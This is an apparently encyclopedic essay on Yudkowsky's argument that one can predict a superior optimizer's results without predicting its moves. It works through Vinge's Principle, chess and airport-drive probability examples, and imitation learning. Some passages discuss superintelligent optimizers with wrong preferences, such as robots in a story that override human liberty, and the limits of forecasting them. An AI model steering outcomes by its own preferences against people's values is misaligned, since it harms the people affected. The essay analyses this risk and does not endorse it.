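# Expected creative surprises: predicting that a superior optimizer's outcome will be good without predicting its details

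## Predicting an optimizer's moves and predicting its results

An amateur playing chess against a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, but she can predict who will win. Outside chess, can people facing a much better planner than themselves also predict the outcome without predicting the steps? And if that planner shares their goals, can they reasonably expect a good result that none of them could have described beforehand?

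In three blog posts on successive days in October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that an onlooker who can't predict an optimizer's moves can still predict that its outcome will be good. In the first, *Expected Creative Surprises*, he wrote of "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The second, *Belief in Intelligence*, illustrates the idea with Garry Kasparov's chess and a friend's drive to the airport, and the third, *Aiming at the Target*, puts it in terms of preferences. The surprises are creative in that they come from a better idea than the onlooker had, rather than from noise.

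### The terms, from one chess position

In one chess endgame, White has a king on g6 and a rook on a1, Black has only a king on g8, and it is White's turn. Moving the rook to a8 is checkmate, because the rook attacks the whole back row and White's king covers the three squares in front of Black's king, leaving it nowhere to go.

The position with the rook on a8 is one of an enormous number of final positions in which White has won. Together they form an *outcome class*, a set of outcomes that share a property. Chess has three outcome classes that matter (White wins, Black wins, draws), and a simple rule assigns every finished game to one of them. The forecast "White will win" doesn't pick out a particular position, but it rules out every Black win and every draw, so it can turn out to be wrong.

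A *preference ordering* ranks possible outcomes from worse to better, and the player uses this ranking to choose. White's ordering puts a loss below a draw and a draw below a win. In the notation of *Aiming at the Target*, X > Y means that the player prefers X to Y, and X ~ Y means that the player is indifferent between them. White is indifferent between checkmate now and checkmate twenty moves later, unless White also cares how long the game takes. The ranking must not be circular. Biologists know of cases where gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, and in *Optimization* (2008) Yudkowsky declined to count this as optimization. An ordering also doesn't specify *how much* better one outcome is than another. Predicting whether White would trade a certain draw for an even chance of winning or losing requires a utility function, which assigns numbers to the outcomes, and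 a set of probabilities.

An *optimizer* is any process that steers the world towards outcomes high in some preference ordering. The person playing White is an optimizer, as are a chess program and, in Yudkowsky's usage, natural selection, which has no mind. Readers of his posts argued over whether a star should count, since on one theory stars maximize the production of entropy, and Yudkowsky said that it should not. His rule of thumb in *Optimization* was to call a process an optimizer when it is easier to predict by thinking about its goals than by tracking its internal state. A strong chess program qualifies because it is easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves. A billiard table does not, because normally the only way to learn where the balls will stop is to follow them from one collision to the next.

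### Campbell's letter and Vinge's Principle

The problem first troubled Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His story *Bookworm, Run!* appeared in the March 1966 issue of *Analog*, edited by John W. Campbell. Its hero is a chimpanzee made more intelligent by a computer link. The natural sequel would have followed the first human to receive the same treatment, but Vinge never wrote it. He once tried something similar and sent it to Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

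Vinge told this story in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that *Vinge's Law* quotes at length. He concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. He had been extrapolating technology in a straightforward way when he found himself falling "over an abyss". Once there are intelligences greater than our own, he wrote, history reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He gave the example that Mark Twain could have predicted television but a dog could not.

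Yudkowsky's version of this for fiction is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Authors can cheat by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, or by decreeing that a clever-sounding plan works. A novelist can also write that her genius character won a chess match, but she cannot come up with the character's moves herself.

The real-world version is called Vinge's Principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the reigning world chess champion in 1997 (Arbital, *Deep Blue*). If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could make those moves yourself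 and play at least as well as it does. So if you cannot play that well, you cannot predict all its moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its exact moves when they made it superhuman.

The principle claims less than it may seem to.

- It lapses where people already know the best play. Everyone can predict what Deep Blue would do with White in the endgame above. It bites only in a *rich domain*, one with too many possibilities for people to have found the best strategies in it.
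- It concerns prediction "without machine aid". A reader of the Arbital entry objected that somebody could work through Deep Blue's whole calculation with pencil and paper and so arrive at every move. That is true in principle, and it would take an unfeasible amount of time.
- It denies exact and complete prediction, so an amateur may still guess an obvious recapture. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, where he turns the principle into a proof by contradiction, says outright that better-than-random forecasting remains possible.
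- It does not imply that the stronger player can read the weaker one. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target* thought the champion would have the harder time of it: he knows that the amateur will blunder sooner or later, and has no way of knowing when.

Ada Lovelace remarked that Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that computers very often took him by surprise. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, classes the surprises Turing had in mind as trivial ones, which come from our limited power to store and process data. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines that learn "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers".

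### Three claims that people run together

At least three different claims range from "nobody can foresee the moves" to "nobody can foresee anything", and the first is easily mistaken for the last. Vinge's Principle, which is about moves, establishes only part of one of these claims.

The most sweeping claim is that we can know nothing about agents smarter than ourselves, and Vinge (1993) comes close to making it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He describes the arrival of superhuman intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded", and reports that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling a conference in 1982 that what came after that arrival would be "fundamentally unintelligible", and compared us to a goldfish to whom someone tries to explain the twenty-first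 century.

He probably didn't mean this strictly. In a September 1998 mailing-list debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he made the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before, and he left open what the world would look like afterward. In the same debate, Hal Finney addressed the comparison with lower animals. A butterfly has no idea what people are, but it avoids large moving creatures, and this correct part of its model of humanity keeps it alive. We might hold a few similarly crude but true beliefs about minds far above ours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed starting with what the laws of physics rule out. A single well-founded prediction is enough to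 refute a claim of total ignorance.

We can know a smarter agent's goals and still not know its results, just as we know that a gambler at a fair roulette wheel wants to win but can't predict whether he will leave richer. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives a reason to think that parts of the physical world are similarly unpredictable to any observer, however intelligent. In chaotic systems, uncertainty at the scale of atoms grows until the large-scale motion can't be forecast.

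Yudkowsky claims that we can sometimes predict an agent's results without being able to predict its actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after this condition, in which we grow less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of its final outcome as we come to think it more intelligent. The entry explicitly rejects the idea that we are helpless before smarter minds. But it requires the forecaster to know the agent's goal and also believe that the agent has the power to achieve it, a power the gambler lacks. Bostrom reasoned similarly when he suggested that a civilization with very advanced technology could make the world conform to its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly where the world was likely to settle.

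Yampolskiy accepts, despite his paper's title, that people can typically predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without predicting its intermediate steps. He holds that developers of a superhuman system may know its ultimate goals but cannot know its step-by-step plan.

Observers can also recognise a capable optimizer without knowing its goals. In an example from Arbital, people come across a giant alien machine threaded with superconducting cables. They could recognise the cables as an excellent way of moving electricity and infer that the builders were very capable, without knowing what the electricity was for.

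### The argument and its three premises

The more intelligent he thinks someone is, Yudkowsky wrote in *Aiming at the Target*, the more probability he will put on outcomes high in *that person's* preference ordering. This says nothing yet about good outcomes. The amateur at the chessboard uses exactly this reasoning to predict her own defeat. Getting from "the optimizer will succeed" to "the result will be good" takes a further assumption about what the optimizer prefers, and both steps assume that there is something good to be had. Written out, the argument is a conditional with three premises:

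1. *Capability premise:* the optimizer is good enough at this kind of problem to reach outcomes high in its ordering.
2. *Preference premise:* its ordering ranks outcomes as we would want them ranked.
3. *Attainability premise:* a good outcome lies within reach from where the optimizer starts.

If all three conditions hold, the outcome will probably be good, although nobody can predict exactly what it will be or which steps will lead to it. One can accept this claim and still believe that nothing that exists today meets all three conditions.

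In the endgame, the premises can fail separately. Suppose you bet on White. A beginner playing White also wants White to win but may not see the mate, so the capability premise fails. A master bribed to draw sees the mate and avoids it, so the preference premise fails. Now suppose you bet on Black, and the strongest chess program plays the black king. It has the skill and the right preference ordering, but it cannot win because a lone king cannot give checkmate. The best it can get is a draw, and only if White makes a mistake.

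Attainability is often a matter of degree and depends on the opponent. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, puts DeepMind's AlphaZero at about 3,500 points on the Elo scale of chess ratings and a grandmaster at about 2,500. It uses an estimate that a pawn is worth roughly 200 points, so taking away AlphaZero's queen should lower its rating to about 1,500, and the grandmaster should then beat it reliably. This prediction is calculated from ratings, not taken from a match. Yudkowsky also allowed for this kind of case. If a powerful enemy stands in the way, he expects the more intelligent side to "lose less badly", which is a much weaker forecast than that it will win.

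We need a convention for separating capability from attainability. One reader complained that Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence could equally define power, since a foolish person with enough money also gets what they want. A reply in the same discussion used "intelligence" only for the cleverness of the agent's source code and "power" for the resources it has. Under that distinction, cleverness belongs to the capability premise, while resources, opponents and the starting position belong to attainability.

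Critics question different premises of the argument. The objection that it cannot be tested concerns how observers come to believe the capability and preference premises. If they infer both from the outcome, no outcome could count against either premise. The objection that the argument proves too much concerns capability and attainability. If an agent is assumed to be skilled enough, the reasoning seems to imply a good result even where none is possible. Two other objections concern the preference premise. One is that people might not recognise the outcome as good. The words "as we would want" do not settle whether the judgement that matters is the one people make before the optimizer acts or the one they make afterwards. The other is that the optimizer's preferences might be only almost right. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *Optimization* that "some possible minds will be steering the future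 into regions that are not good". If an optimizer ranks bad outcomes highest and is capable of reaching them, the same reasoning predicts a bad surprise.

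## The case that results can be predicted without the moves

### Kasparov, Mr. G and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky could not predict what move Garry Kasparov would make in a given position. In *Belief in Intelligence* he asked what he expected to see when he called Kasparov a highly intelligent chess player, and whether the description was just another way of saying that he had no idea what Kasparov would do.

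Yudkowsky made the question harder by adding a second player, "Mr. G", a grandmaster with no prospect of becoming world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak at chess to tell Kasparov and Mr. G apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his forecasts for the two match in every position. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player. If that belief has any content, it must lead him to expect something different from the two men.

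The difference lies in his forecast of the result. When Kasparov plays Mr. G, Yudkowsky expects the final position to fall in the outcome class "Kasparov wins". (He counts resignation as a legal move, so a resigned game also has a final position.) The way he divides his probability among a Kasparov win, a Mr. G win and a draw reflects how much better he thinks Kasparov is. Somebody who thought the two men equal might give each a 30 per cent chance of winning and leave 40 per cent for a draw, while somebody who thought Kasparov far stronger might give him an 80 per cent chance. These two people could agree about every move and still bet against each other on the game.

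In Yudkowsky's second example, which involves no opponent, he is visiting a distant city and a friend who lives there offers to drive him to the airport. He doesn't know the neighbourhood, so he can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, let alone the whole sequence of turns. But he is confident enough that they will reach the airport to get into the car. He would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city and had to take a different route.

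Yudkowsky thought this a remarkable position for a forecaster. People ordinarily forecast a physical process by starting from its present state and working forwards, as in a precise model of the solar system that moves every planet step by step. Sometimes they can skip the steps. If a coin starts out showing heads and turns over once a minute, it shows heads again after a hundred minutes because a hundred is even, and the same rule gives the face at any other minute. The passenger's reasoning, by contrast, gives the end of the journey but none of the turns, and it works without the starting point.

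The forecast requires the passenger to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight (the preference premise), and that the friend can plan a route and knows the city well enough to do so (the capability premise). It also relies on the attainability premise, which Yudkowsky does not list here. The roads have to be open, and the flight must not have left already.

These few facts can replace a simulation because the friend chooses each turn by comparing it with the map. If the city had a different layout, or if a road were closed, the friend would turn differently and still end up at the airport. Since the layout hardly affects the destination, a passenger who only wants to know the destination can ignore it. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* thought this removed the mystery. He argued that people choose their actions to produce a result, so we can know the result without knowing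 the actions, as we can with a thermostat. For example, several readers of the blog had announced that they would attend a meet-up on a Saturday, and he predicted that it had taken place and that most of them had been there. He knew nothing about where they had started from or how they had travelled.

The same reader also disputed the astronomy. He wrote that astronomers fit the parameters of an orbit around the Sun, correct for the pull of the other planets, and read off the position for any date. This method exists, but the most precise modern tables of planetary positions come from simulating the planets' motion step by step, as Yudkowsky described. The reader's method is in any case like the coin, since it gives the planet's position on every date along the way.

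### A player that draws its moves from your forecasts

Kasparov and Mr. G are both experts. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky drew a sharper comparison, between an expert and a machine. The machine plays badly, even though his forecast for each move is the same for both.

Suppose you are a weak chess player, and for each position you are shown, you estimate how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move. You would spread your probability widely, but not evenly. At the start of the game, he is more likely to advance his king's pawn two squares than his king's knight's pawn. He will almost certainly not make a move that lets his opponent checkmate him at once. He will probably not leave his queen where his opponent can take it, though he might, for a reason you have missed.

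Now a computer plays chess by drawing each move at random, with the probabilities you wrote down. If you gave a move 7 per cent, the computer plays it 7 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky named the version built from his own guesses RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". Arbital's version, RandomBlue, uses Deep Blue as the expert.

Yudkowsky adds that the forecasts should be *calibrated*, which means that of all the moves to which you give a 10 per cent chance, the expert makes about one in ten. Even a weak player can achieve this by giving every legal move the same probability. If the expert has 37 legal moves, each gets 1/37, and exactly one of them will happen. You can therefore be calibrated without knowing anything about which moves are likelier. A better forecaster also has *discrimination*, the ability to put high probabilities on things that happen and low ones on things that don't.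 In Yudkowsky's example, two people answer ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90 per cent sure of each answer and gets one wrong, and the other is 80 per cent sure of each and gets two wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first discriminates better.

Yudkowsky argues that a machine built from your forecasts of Kasparov's moves would play badly even if those forecasts were calibrated. Calibration matters to the argument because it rules out systematic error in the forecasts as the explanation for the bad play.

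When you play this machine, RYK, you forecast each of its moves exactly as you would if Kasparov were in its place. Yet you expect to lose to Kasparov and to beat RYK easily. Yudkowsky adds that RYK plays far worse than he does, because he would always play the best move he could see, whereas RYK plays that move only as often as he expects Kasparov to.

### Why the friend arrives and the random driver does not

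The drive to the airport shows how the same predictions about the steps can accompany opposite predictions about the result. Suppose the route has five junctions, each with three possible turns. Only one turn at each junction is right, and a single wrong turn means a missed flight. The passenger knows nothing about the city, so she gives each turn a probability of 1/3.

Her friend knows the way and takes the correct turn 98 per cent of the time, so the chance that he gets all five correct is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. For a random driver, who picks each turn by rolling a die, the chance is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.004. At every junction, the passenger gives each driver a 1/3 chance of turning left, 1/3 of going straight on and 1/3 of turning right.

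To see where the difference comes from, look at a single junction and ask how likely each *combination* of turn and road layout is. For the friend, the passenger's probabilities are these:

| Turn the friend takes | Left is right way | Straight on is right way | Right is right way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.327 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.333 |
| Straight on | 0.003 | 0.327 | 0.003 | 0.333 |
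| Right | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.327 | 0.333 |

The column of totals is the passenger's forecast of the turn, and every entry is 1/3. The chance of taking the right turn is the sum of the three diagonal cells, where the turn matches the layout, which is 0.98. For the random driver, all nine cells are 1/9, or 0.111, so the totals are again 1/3 each, but the diagonal adds up to only 1/3. The passenger's forecasts of the turns include only the totals, not the individual cells.

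In general, write *a* for the whole series of actions, *s* for the state of the world that the forecaster does not know (here, the map), and W(a, s) for a number that is 1 if those actions succeed in that state and 0 if they fail. Then

P(success) = Σ P(a, s) × W(a, s), summed over every combination of *a* and *s*.

The joint probability P(a, s) equals P(s) × P(a | s), the probability of the state times the probability of the actions given that state. The friend knows the map, so his actions depend on the state. The random driver's actions are independent of the state, so for him P(a | s) is just P(a), and the joint probability is P(a) × P(s). Both drivers have the same P(a), and the city has the same P(s) whoever is driving. They differ only in how strongly their actions are correlated with the state. The friend's advantage comes entirely from that correlation, which even an accurate list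 of probabilities for his turns does not include.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) found the same structure while studying a practical problem at DeepMind. They asked what happens when a program learns to predict an expert and then acts on its own predictions. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. An observer who doesn't know gives each box a probability of 1/2, and a program that imitates the expert by drawing from this forecast opens each box half the time. The expert opens box 1 as often as the imitator does but wins the prize every time, while the imitator wins it half the time.

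The sum also explains why RYK is weaker than Yudkowsky himself. Give the passenger some knowledge of the city, so that at each junction she has a favourite turn, and give her a friend who never errs. Her forecast of the friend's turn is then the same as her belief about which turn is right. If she thinks her favourite is right with probability 0.8, and gives 0.1 to each of the others, she would take the right turn 80 per cent of the time if she drove herself, because she would always take her favourite. A random copy of the friend takes her favourite only 80 per cent of the time and otherwise takes a turn that she thinks is probably wrong. It gets the junction right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.66. Over five junctions the small differences multiply:

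| Passenger's probability for her favourite turn | Friend arrives | Passenger arrives, driving herself | Random copy of the friend arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This implies that a machine that drew from your forecast of *your own* next move would play about as well as you do, and would therefore beat a machine that drew from your forecast of Kasparov's, which puzzled one reader of Yudkowsky's post. The middle rows of the table show why. Your copy reliably makes your favourite choice because you know what you would do, but you are unsure what the expert would do, and the random draw turns that uncertainty into mistakes. Asking "what would Kasparov play here?" can still be useful if you then play the most likely answer instead of drawing one at random.

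The gap closes as the forecaster learns what the expert knows. Another reader imagined a machine that sampled its moves from Kasparov's own forecasts of what he would play, and predicted that it would be very strong. In the limit, a player who had worked out chess completely would put all the probability on correct moves, so a machine that sampled from his forecasts would also play perfectly.

A copy can also close part of the gap by learning as it goes. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) gives a general formula for an imitator that lacks the expert's hidden knowledge. At each step, the imitator averages what the expert would do in each possible hidden state, weighted by that state's current probability. Only the effects of its earlier actions may change those weights. A random driver who turns left and reaches a dead end learns about the map from the dead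 end, but not from his choice to turn left, which he made by rolling a die. Ortega and colleagues report that under broad conditions an imitator that follows this rule ends up acting like the expert. In the five-junction drive, it can't learn in time, because the first wrong turn already makes the passenger miss her flight.

### Chess, where both players see the whole board

In chess, both players see every piece and know the rules, and the moves alone decide who wins. So what could the expert's moves be correlated with?

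For a sufficiently powerful forecaster the answer would be nothing, and we can show this with the chain rule of probability. The probability of a complete game is the probability of its first move, times the probability of the second move given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

Suppose a forecaster gives each move the same probability whether Kasparov or his random copy is playing, whatever has happened in the game so far. Suppose she also expects you to answer both opponents in the same way. The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so each possible game has the same probability against either opponent. If the forecaster also has *logical omniscience*, the ability to know every consequence of what she already knows, she can add up the probabilities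 of all the games that Black wins. She must get the same total for Kasparov as for the copy. A logically omniscient forecaster therefore cannot make identical forecasts of the moves but different forecasts of the result, as Yudkowsky does.

In a very small game, the opponent makes two moves with two options each and wins only if he chooses correctly both times. An amateur can't tell which options are correct, so she gives each a probability of 1/2, and by the chain rule each of the four possible lines of play has a probability of 1/4. Exactly one line wins, so she gives the random copy a 1/4 chance of winning. But she also knows that the expert wins this game nine times out of ten, so she gives him a 0.9 chance.

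An omniscient forecaster can't combine those numbers, because she knows which line wins. If she thinks the expert will win with probability 0.9, she has to give that line probability 0.9, which means giving the correct option about 0.95 at each move instead of 1/2. A random copy that drew its moves from these forecasts would also win nine times out of ten.

In the airport example, by contrast, even a passenger who could do any calculation could hold Yudkowsky's pair of beliefs. She gives "left, left, right, straight on, left" the same probability, 1/243, for both drivers. Whether those turns lead to the airport also depends on the map, which she has never seen and can't work out by reasoning. In chess, the moves alone determine the result, and an amateur can't work it out from them only because the calculation is beyond her. Yudkowsky acknowledges the same limit in himself when he says he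 has no explicit probability distribution over entire games.

So for a real player, the unknown state *s* consists of facts that follow from the rules of chess but that she has not worked out, such as whether a certain queen sacrifice leads to checkmate eleven moves later. Only one answer is possible, but she is uncertain which, just as the passenger is uncertain about the map. The expert has worked out more of these facts, and his moves, unlike the random copy's, are correlated with them. With *s* understood this way, the sum in the previous part applies to chess unchanged. One reader of Yudkowsky's post similarly proposed treating ignorance of logical consequences as asymmetric information, in which one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not.

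Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on artificial superintelligence. Its companion website restates the point with the chess program Stockfish 17 as the expert. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on that site, argues that the rules of chess fix a vast structure of possible games that nobody, including Stockfish, knows in full, and that a stronger player knows relatively more truths about that structure. The page's writers had expected to find this idea in standard computer science and were surprised that they did not.

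Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action describe an agent that stands outside its environment and can "model their environment in every detail". Such an agent has no unfinished calculations, so it never has to rely on another agent's. The kind of forecast Yudkowsky describes makes sense only for a reasoner with limited computing power who faces another that has more, or has used it better.

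Readers also discussed whether RYK is weak simply because it draws its moves one at a time. A move that serves one good plan might follow a move that served another, and the two could achieve nothing together. Another reader replied that most chess programs keep no plan from one move to the next and play superbly. The chain rule supports this reply, because a forecast of each move can take into account all the moves so far. If Kasparov has begun an attack on the king's side, a good forecaster will expect him to continue it, and the copy will mostly continue it too. If the forecaster is omniscient, drawing moves one at a time does not weaken the copy.

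### Updating on a surprising move

The passenger learns something about the city each time her friend makes a turn. Before a junction, she gives left a 1/3 chance of being the way to the airport. If her friend turns left, she raises this to 0.98. If the random driver turns left, she leaves it at 1/3, because he would have turned left just as often if the airport had been somewhere else.

The same reasoning tells a chess player how to respond when an opponent makes a move that she had thought very unlikely. Call a move *sound* if it keeps whatever result the position offers, and suppose that your opponent suddenly gives up his queen. You had looked at this move and given it a 0.1 chance of being sound. If it is sound, you think that the expert would find it and play it with probability 0.5. If it is unsound, he would play it by mistake with probability 0.01. By Bayes' rule,

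P(sound | expert plays it) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 0.85.

When you learn that someone who can see further than you chose a sacrifice, your judgment of the move changes from almost certainly bad to almost certainly good, even though you still haven't found the idea behind it.

The denominator, 0.059, is the probability you gave to the expert making the sacrifice. The random copy therefore also plays it with probability 0.059. It is equally likely to do so whether or not the move is sound, so the chance that the sacrifice is sound remains 0.1. Both opponents have made the same move and surprised you equally, but Yudkowsky says he would groan if the superior player made it and rub his hands if the random one did.

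Arbital derives the update from how Deep Blue chooses. Deep Blue estimates the expected value of every available move and plays the one with the highest estimate. If it plays *z*, then it found EU[z] > EU[y] for every other move *y*, where EU is the estimated value and exact ties are neglected. It therefore ranked *z* above *x*, the move you thought best. The likelier explanation is that *z* is much better than you realised, rather than that you overrated *x*, because *z* also had to beat all the other moves. You should also think somewhat worse of the moves Deep Blue passed over. None of this follows for RandomBlue. It picked a move that you had good reason to think poor, so you can expect to win sooner than you did before it moved.

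A program that confuses the two cases can reach false conclusions. In the box example, suppose the imitating program opens box 1 at random and then updates as though the expert had opened it. It concludes that the prize must be in box 1, and it would have been equally certain about box 2 if it had opened that. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and they illustrate it with an imagined restaurant chatbot that treats its own statement that cheeseburgers are on the menu as evidence that they are. The remedy is for the program to treat its own choices as outside interventions, which carry no information about the prior state of the world, and to learn only from their effects.

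Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that the player will win. This does not follow from the calculation above, and it holds only when the expert makes very few mistakes. Suppose that an ordinary move would leave the expert with a 0.90 chance of winning, and that the queen sacrifice raises this to 0.99 if it is sound and lowers it to 0.30 if it isn't. With a posterior of 0.85 that the move is sound, his chance of winning is about 0.88, slightly lower than after an ordinary move, even though you now think much better of the sacrifice. But if he plays such a move unsoundly only half as often, with probability 0.005, the posterior rises to 0.92 and his chance of winning to 0.93, so Yudkowsky's claim holds.

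Your forecast of the game before a move must equal the average of your forecasts after each possible move, weighted by how likely each move is. So if surprising moves raise the expert's chances, the moves you expected must lower them, though only slightly, because they are much more likely. A forecaster who grew more confident in Kasparov after every one of his moves would be making an error.

The update also depends on knowing whom you are playing. Suppose you play online and believe your opponent is equally likely to be the expert or the random copy. Both would make the sacrifice with probability 0.059, so seeing it doesn't help you tell which one you are playing. The chance that the move is sound becomes the average of 0.85 and 0.10, or about 0.47. You will learn more as the game continues and the sacrifice works or fails.

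### Two objections from readers

One reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that an opponent who picks randomly among legal moves, with equal probability, also combines unpredictable moves with a predictable result. You are confident that you will beat him, and you become more confident as his moves get more bizarre.

He was right, and the airport example makes his point more strongly than he did. The random driver misses the airport with a probability of 242/243, or 99.6 per cent, so the passenger can predict the end of the random driver's journey more confidently than the end of her friend's, where her confidence is only 90 per cent. A predictable outcome from unpredictable steps therefore does not prove intelligence.

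But the two forecasts require different information. The passenger can forecast the random driver's failure by counting routes. There are 243, he is equally likely to take any of them, and 242 of them don't lead to the airport. If she applied the same count to her friend, she would wrongly conclude that he too will almost certainly miss the airport. To forecast his arrival, she also needs to know that he is trying to get there and knows how. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* drew the same distinction between a pinball machine and Kasparov. He argued that the probabilities of the ball's individual bounces are enough to work out where it ends up, whereas predicting the result of Kasparov's game also requires knowing that he wants to win.

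Only the forecast for the friend depends on the passenger's goal. If she asks to go to the railway station, and only one of the 243 routes leads there, she will expect the friend to arrive there instead of at the airport. The random driver still has a 1 in 243 chance of reaching either place. Similarly, if Kasparov had secretly decided to lose, he would very probably lose, but the random player's chances do not depend on what anyone wants.

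The second objection concerns calibration. Yudkowsky wrote that RYK would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make, such as opening the game by advancing the king's knight's pawn two squares. Several readers argued that if Kasparov never makes a move, a calibrated forecaster gives it a probability of zero, and a machine that draws from those forecasts never makes it either. One compared Yudkowsky's sentence to Moore's paradox, which concerns statements such as "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", because Yudkowsky seemed to be asserting that Kasparov never plays the move while also giving some probability to his playing it.

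Taken literally, the objection is correct about the opening move. Every game starts from the same position, and Kasparov's games are on record. Somebody who knew for certain that he never opens that way would give the move zero probability, so the machine would not play it. Saying "hardly ever" instead of "never" would have avoided the paradox.

The objection fails as a general point, because calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. If you are calibrated and give Kasparov a 1 per cent chance of making each of a thousand strange-looking moves, each in a different position, he will make about ten of them. He might make exactly the ten that work, for reasons you can't see, and reject the other 990 every time he saw those positions. Your forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated. The random copy also makes about ten of the thousand moves, but it picks them at random. On average,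 only 0.1 of its ten moves matches one of Kasparov's, and the rest are blunders.

You could avoid this by giving those 990 moves a probability of zero only if you could tell them apart from the ten, which would require seeing what Kasparov sees. The uniform forecast is the extreme case. It gives each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37 and is perfectly calibrated, but a machine that draws its moves from it makes each blunder as often as the best move.

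## The case for expecting good surprises from the right preferences

Yudkowsky could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew Kasparov was trying to win, and the rules of chess determine who wins. Someone predicting that an optimizer's result will be *good* has no comparable rules for judging it.

### When the target is human value instead of checkmate

Nobody has a complete list of what makes an outcome good. The philosopher William Frankena listed things worth having for their own sake, beginning with life, consciousness, activity, health and strength. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* counts more than 25 further items on his list and still calls it incomplete.

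Leaving something out of the preferences also matters more than it does in chess, where checkmate is a full win even if White has sacrificed the queen and both rooks. In the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, which Yudkowsky uses as a warning, robots keep people safe from death and pain but disregard their liberty. That future is terrible even though it provides two things people want. People also disagree about how to rank outcomes, whereas chess players agree that checkmate is a win.

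All this puts much more weight on the preference premise. Let *p* be the probability that the optimizer's preferences are right, and *c* the probability that an optimizer with the right preferences reaches a good outcome. If wrong preferences almost never produce a good outcome by luck, then

P(good outcome) ≈ p × c.

When we forecast that Kasparov will win, *p*, the chance that his preferences are right, is close to 1 because everybody knows he wants to win. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on his skill. Suppose instead that you think an optimizer's preferences have a 0.6 chance of being right. If *c*, the chance that it achieves what it prefers, is 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is 0.30. If the optimizer becomes capable enough to raise *c* to 0.99, the chance of a good outcome is 0.59. More skill can't raise that chance above 0.6, so anyone who wants to be more confident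 has to learn something about the preferences.

### A hope without a picture

In January 2009 Yudkowsky applied the same idea to people's feelings about their own futures. He wrote that "a justified expectation of pleasant surprises" keeps us interested in life. He had been playing a computer game that showed from the start every ability his character could later acquire, darkened but fully described. He suspected that this was a design mistake, because he got all the good news at once and then had a long time to compare his weak character with what it might become.

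He asked his readers to imagine two worlds where people become more capable as they age. In one, everybody knows which abilities come with seniority. In the other, older people refuse to discuss some of them, and the young have to wait to find out. The second world seemed more alive to him, because he would want to stay alive to see what happened next. He admitted he could not think of a good experiment showing that a surprise gives more pleasure than a gift announced in advance. The next day he also warned that people who dwell on a detailed happy future can lose the energy for their present lives.

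We know less about the future than about the past, so an honest belief about the future has to be less detailed. Vagueness is still usually a flaw in a forecast, and Yudkowsky's examples were herbal remedies whose benefits nobody can observe and prophecies that nothing could refute. The error he wanted to avoid was expecting one specific pleasant event for only vague reasons.

He thought the best justification for the hope is experience. Somebody who has often had pleasant surprises, at irregular intervals, has grounds to expect more of them without knowing what they will be. One reader said he does something like this in the first minutes of a film, when he judges the film-makers' craft to decide whether he can trust them for the next two hours, without trying to guess the plot. Another said that when he reads mysteries by writers he trusts, he can similarly predict that the answer will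 come and that he will enjoy it.

These forecasts, like the airport passenger's forecast about her friend, are about a maker and depend on the maker's record. A director's earlier films are evidence about her next one, and a lifetime of pleasant surprises is evidence that ordinary life will bring more. But those surprises are very weak evidence about the preferences of an optimizer that has never acted before. Religious believers who trust in providence face a similar question about their grounds for that trust.

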